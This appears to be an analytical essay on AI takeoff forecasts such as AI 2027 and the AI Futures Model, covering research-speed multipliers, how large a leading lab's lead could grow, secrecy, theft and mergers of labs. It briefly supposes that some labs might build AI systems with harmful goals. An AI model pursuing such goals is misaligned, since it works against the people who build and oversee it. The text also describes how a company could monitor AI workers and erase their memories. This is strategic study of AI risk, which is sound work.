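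The division still works if OpenBrain absorbs everything the rest of the field discovers, and if the multiplier also covers that outside progress. In that case, OpenBrain and humanity would advance at the same pace without AI. But most of the evidence for the multiplier comes from questions about one company's work, such as how much faster research would go if everyone there were as good as its best researchers. The answers are weak evidence about the academics and rival labs whose work OpenBrain uses.

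OpenBrain's share of the useful research could make a large difference to how long the takeoff lasts. Suppose that OpenBrain does 60% of this research, outsiders keep their old pace and the two contributions add together. As the multiplier grows, the outside work becomes negligible, and OpenBrain advances at about 60% of the speed that Kokotajlo and Lifland assume. A takeoff that they expect to last one year would then last up to 20 months. If OpenBrain did only a fifth of the research, the takeoff would last roughly four years.

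The forecast switches units in other places too. In the interview, Lifland describes the human-only time as how long the humans at OpenBrain would need, rather than how long humanity would need. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the superintelligent researcher against OpenBrain's staff, but measure superintelligence against professionals across each field. Their estimate of 19 years starts from about 10 years of accumulated research at the 2025 rate, but they don't specify whose research this is.

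The multiplier is also an awkward way to compare two companies, because Kokotajlo and Lifland use OpenBrain's staff and computing power as the human baseline for every company. Otherwise, a company's multiplier would jump whenever it dismissed people it no longer needed. The multiplier therefore measures how good the AI systems are, and a smaller rival with the same systems would have the same multiplier but gain more relative to its own staff.

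### The later model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced this method in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025). They renamed the multiplier "AI R&D uplift" and defined the early milestones mainly for one company.

An **automated coder** can replace a project's entire coding staff. An AI qualifies if a present-day company could replace all its human coders with it and still work as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, while spending at most 5% of its compute on the replacement. This is a much lower bar than the one for the superhuman coder, which had to match a workforce 30 times as large and 30 times as fast.

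A **superhuman AI researcher** must also match the company's best researcher in research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The detailed definition places the AI inside one project and compares it with that project's researchers, although the AI Futures Project also describes such a system as "making all human researchers obsolete", which could refer to everyone in the field. A company could have this AI and still rely on outside papers and software, so the milestone is a form of lab automation.

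Progress after coding is automated is also slower in the new model, so a lead of a few months matters less. With the settings for AI 2027, each doubling of the multiplier took about 30% less time than the last. In the new model's median case, if only research taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, although doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. Unlike the old model, the new one includes growth in computing power, which speeds up progress. In the interview, recorded earlier in 2026, Lifland put his median time from automated coder to superintelligence at two years, with a one in five chance that it takes more than ten.

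### Why the scenario has only one leader

Kokotajlo wrote in the December 2025 update that he expected much the same events as in AI 2027, perhaps a year or two later. But he no longer expected any one company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain.

Lifland said in the interview that the scenario has one leader because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team began writing in early 2024, and the simplest assumption was that this would continue. The race looked closer by the time they published, but changing the scenario to match would have meant rewriting much of the story. He now thinks they could have foreseen a close race, because OpenAI's early lead came mostly from using far more compute than anyone else, and they should have realised that the compute would spread among several companies.

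He thinks that in a close race, companies would release their models sooner than in the story, so outsiders would have access to nearly the best AI. The companies could also check one another's power. But they might take more risks because they distrust each other, and some might build AI systems with harmful goals while others did not.

A close race might not stay close, though. Lifland expects advantages to build up during a fast takeoff, when a two-month lead can mean a large gap in ability. The leader could buy chips from its competitors, because the chips would be worth far more running better AI. The government might also come to rely on one company's systems and favour its chief executive, which could be enough to crush competitors whose models are nearly as good.

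### How large the gaps have been

The public record also suggests that gaps between competing models are small. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index from OpenAI in November 2025. A month earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models on the index by about three months on average. The four months between o1 and R1 fit this pattern.

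In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute measured something slightly different, which was how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls once some model has reached it. He found that it fell roughly 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about seven to ten months to match the leader's current model. Scher called his analysis quick and possibly mistaken. It also tracks the most efficient models at each date, whereas Mertens and colleagues, who found much smaller shared gains, averaged over all developers.

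These figures date from 2025, and leads may have changed since. They also come from public models, but a lab speeds up its research with its best internal model. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, guessed that companies' internal models were 1.2 months ahead of their public ones, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months. On that guess, an open-weight developer that releases its models at once would be a little over four months behind the leader's best internal model. METR's figures for Anthropic suggest that there is still a gap between internal and public models.

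### A rival four months behind

A four-month lag is small while everyone moves at the same pace. Suppose two companies follow the same path, with the rival reaching each point four months after the leader. The leader then automates its research and moves ten times as fast. The table shows progress from that point, measured in months at the old pace.

| Calendar months after the leader automates | Leader's progress | Rival that automates four months later | Gap | Rival that never automates | Gap |
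|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | −2 | 22 | −2 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 8 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 4 | 76 |
| 12 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 8 | 112 |

When the rival automates, it is behind by 40 months of progress at the old pace, but still only four months behind on the calendar. If it never automates, the gap in progress grows by nine of those months every calendar month.

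A rival four months behind lacks the progress the leader made in those four months, so the gap would keep growing if the leader kept speeding up. In AI 2027, OpenBrain goes from superhuman researcher in August to superintelligence in December. A rival four months behind would be at the superhuman researcher stage when OpenBrain reached superintelligence. Based on the medians of 19 and 95 years, people without AI would need more than a century to close that gap.

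This overstates the rival's difficulty if following is easier than leading. Suppose the rival needs only half as much research to reach a point the leader has already passed. It would automate after two months, when it is 20 months behind. It would then progress at 20 times the old pace while the leader progresses at 10, so it would catch up two months later and have nothing left to copy. But this requires the rival to find out what the leader did, and a leader with a good reason to hide its methods could prevent that.

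### What could lengthen a lead

A leading company might try to keep its acceleration entirely secret. Rivals who learned of it would probably race harder, spies would try to steal the models, and the government might slow the company down or take it over. A company whose AI systems do most of the work would also depend less on winning customers and attracting new staff.

AI workers could make secrecy much easier. A company can monitor every message they send, erase their memories and stop them from leaving, none of which it could readily do to thousands of employees. It could move junior researchers to less sensitive projects and let a small group direct the agents. If one of them warned the public that an intelligence explosion had begun, people might dismiss it as hype.

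A company would also probably struggle to keep the secret for long. Large data centres are visible in satellite images, although the images don't easily show whether the chips are serving customers or doing research. Investors want evidence of progress before they hand over tens of billions of dollars, and foreign intelligence agencies might find out. The company could still earn money by selling weaker models, much as labs already do. A company therefore seems more likely to take longer to release its best model than to keep an intelligence explosion entirely secret.

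Long delays in releasing models also hurt the leader, because the outsiders whose papers and software it uses would have to work with weaker AI.

More computing power could extend a company's lead. An automated company could use extra chips to run both more agents and more experiments, whereas a company with weaker AI would still lack researchers good enough to use the chips well. A lead based on chips would also last even if the leader's methods leaked.

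The largest change would come if governments merged several laboratories. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a plan to combine Western work on artificial general intelligence. A merged project would have no Western competitor and more chips than any of its members. It would also do a larger share of the field's research, so losing outside work would slow it less.

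Forethought doubts that merging would reliably increase the lead over China. The combined project might be bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own laboratories, as it does in AI 2027. One project would probably be easier to protect than several, but spies would have more reason to target it. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging is probably harmful, mainly because it would give too much power to too few people. It gives less weight to the argument that the race would be safer with fewer competitors, because regulation could make competition between Western companies less dangerous.

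### What could shorten it

Forethought also suggests rules to limit the lead of a company that automates first. The leader might have to offer cheap access to models close to its best. It might also have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as its best model.

The four-month example roughly shows what the weights rule would do. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a tenfold gain takes about 25 months at the old pace, or two and a half months for a leader moving ten times as fast. After those two and a half months, the rival could buy the model that made the leader's automation possible, instead of building its own after four months. If it had enough chips to use the model as well as the leader does, it would stay 25 months behind instead of 40.

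Theft could shorten the lead more abruptly, since a thief would take the leader's best model. In AI 2027, Chinese leaders worry that they may be able to steal OpenBrain's weights only once. They must choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model while OpenBrain improves its security. Stealing Agent-1 would make their research almost 50% faster, but they would still have fewer chips and get none of OpenBrain's later improvements. As the leader's research speeds up, a stolen model becomes outdated sooner, and so does anything the leader's former researchers could tell a rival.

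Finally, an automated company still needs suppliers, and some of them are its competitors. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Google and Amazon, which also develop their own models. A supplier that saw a customer gaining a lead could raise its prices, put its own research first or refuse to renew a contract. Governments could also interfere, as the United States did when export controls made Anthropic's Fable temporarily unavailable. OpenBrain's lead depends on continued access to chips and electricity, which its agents can't replace by writing better software.
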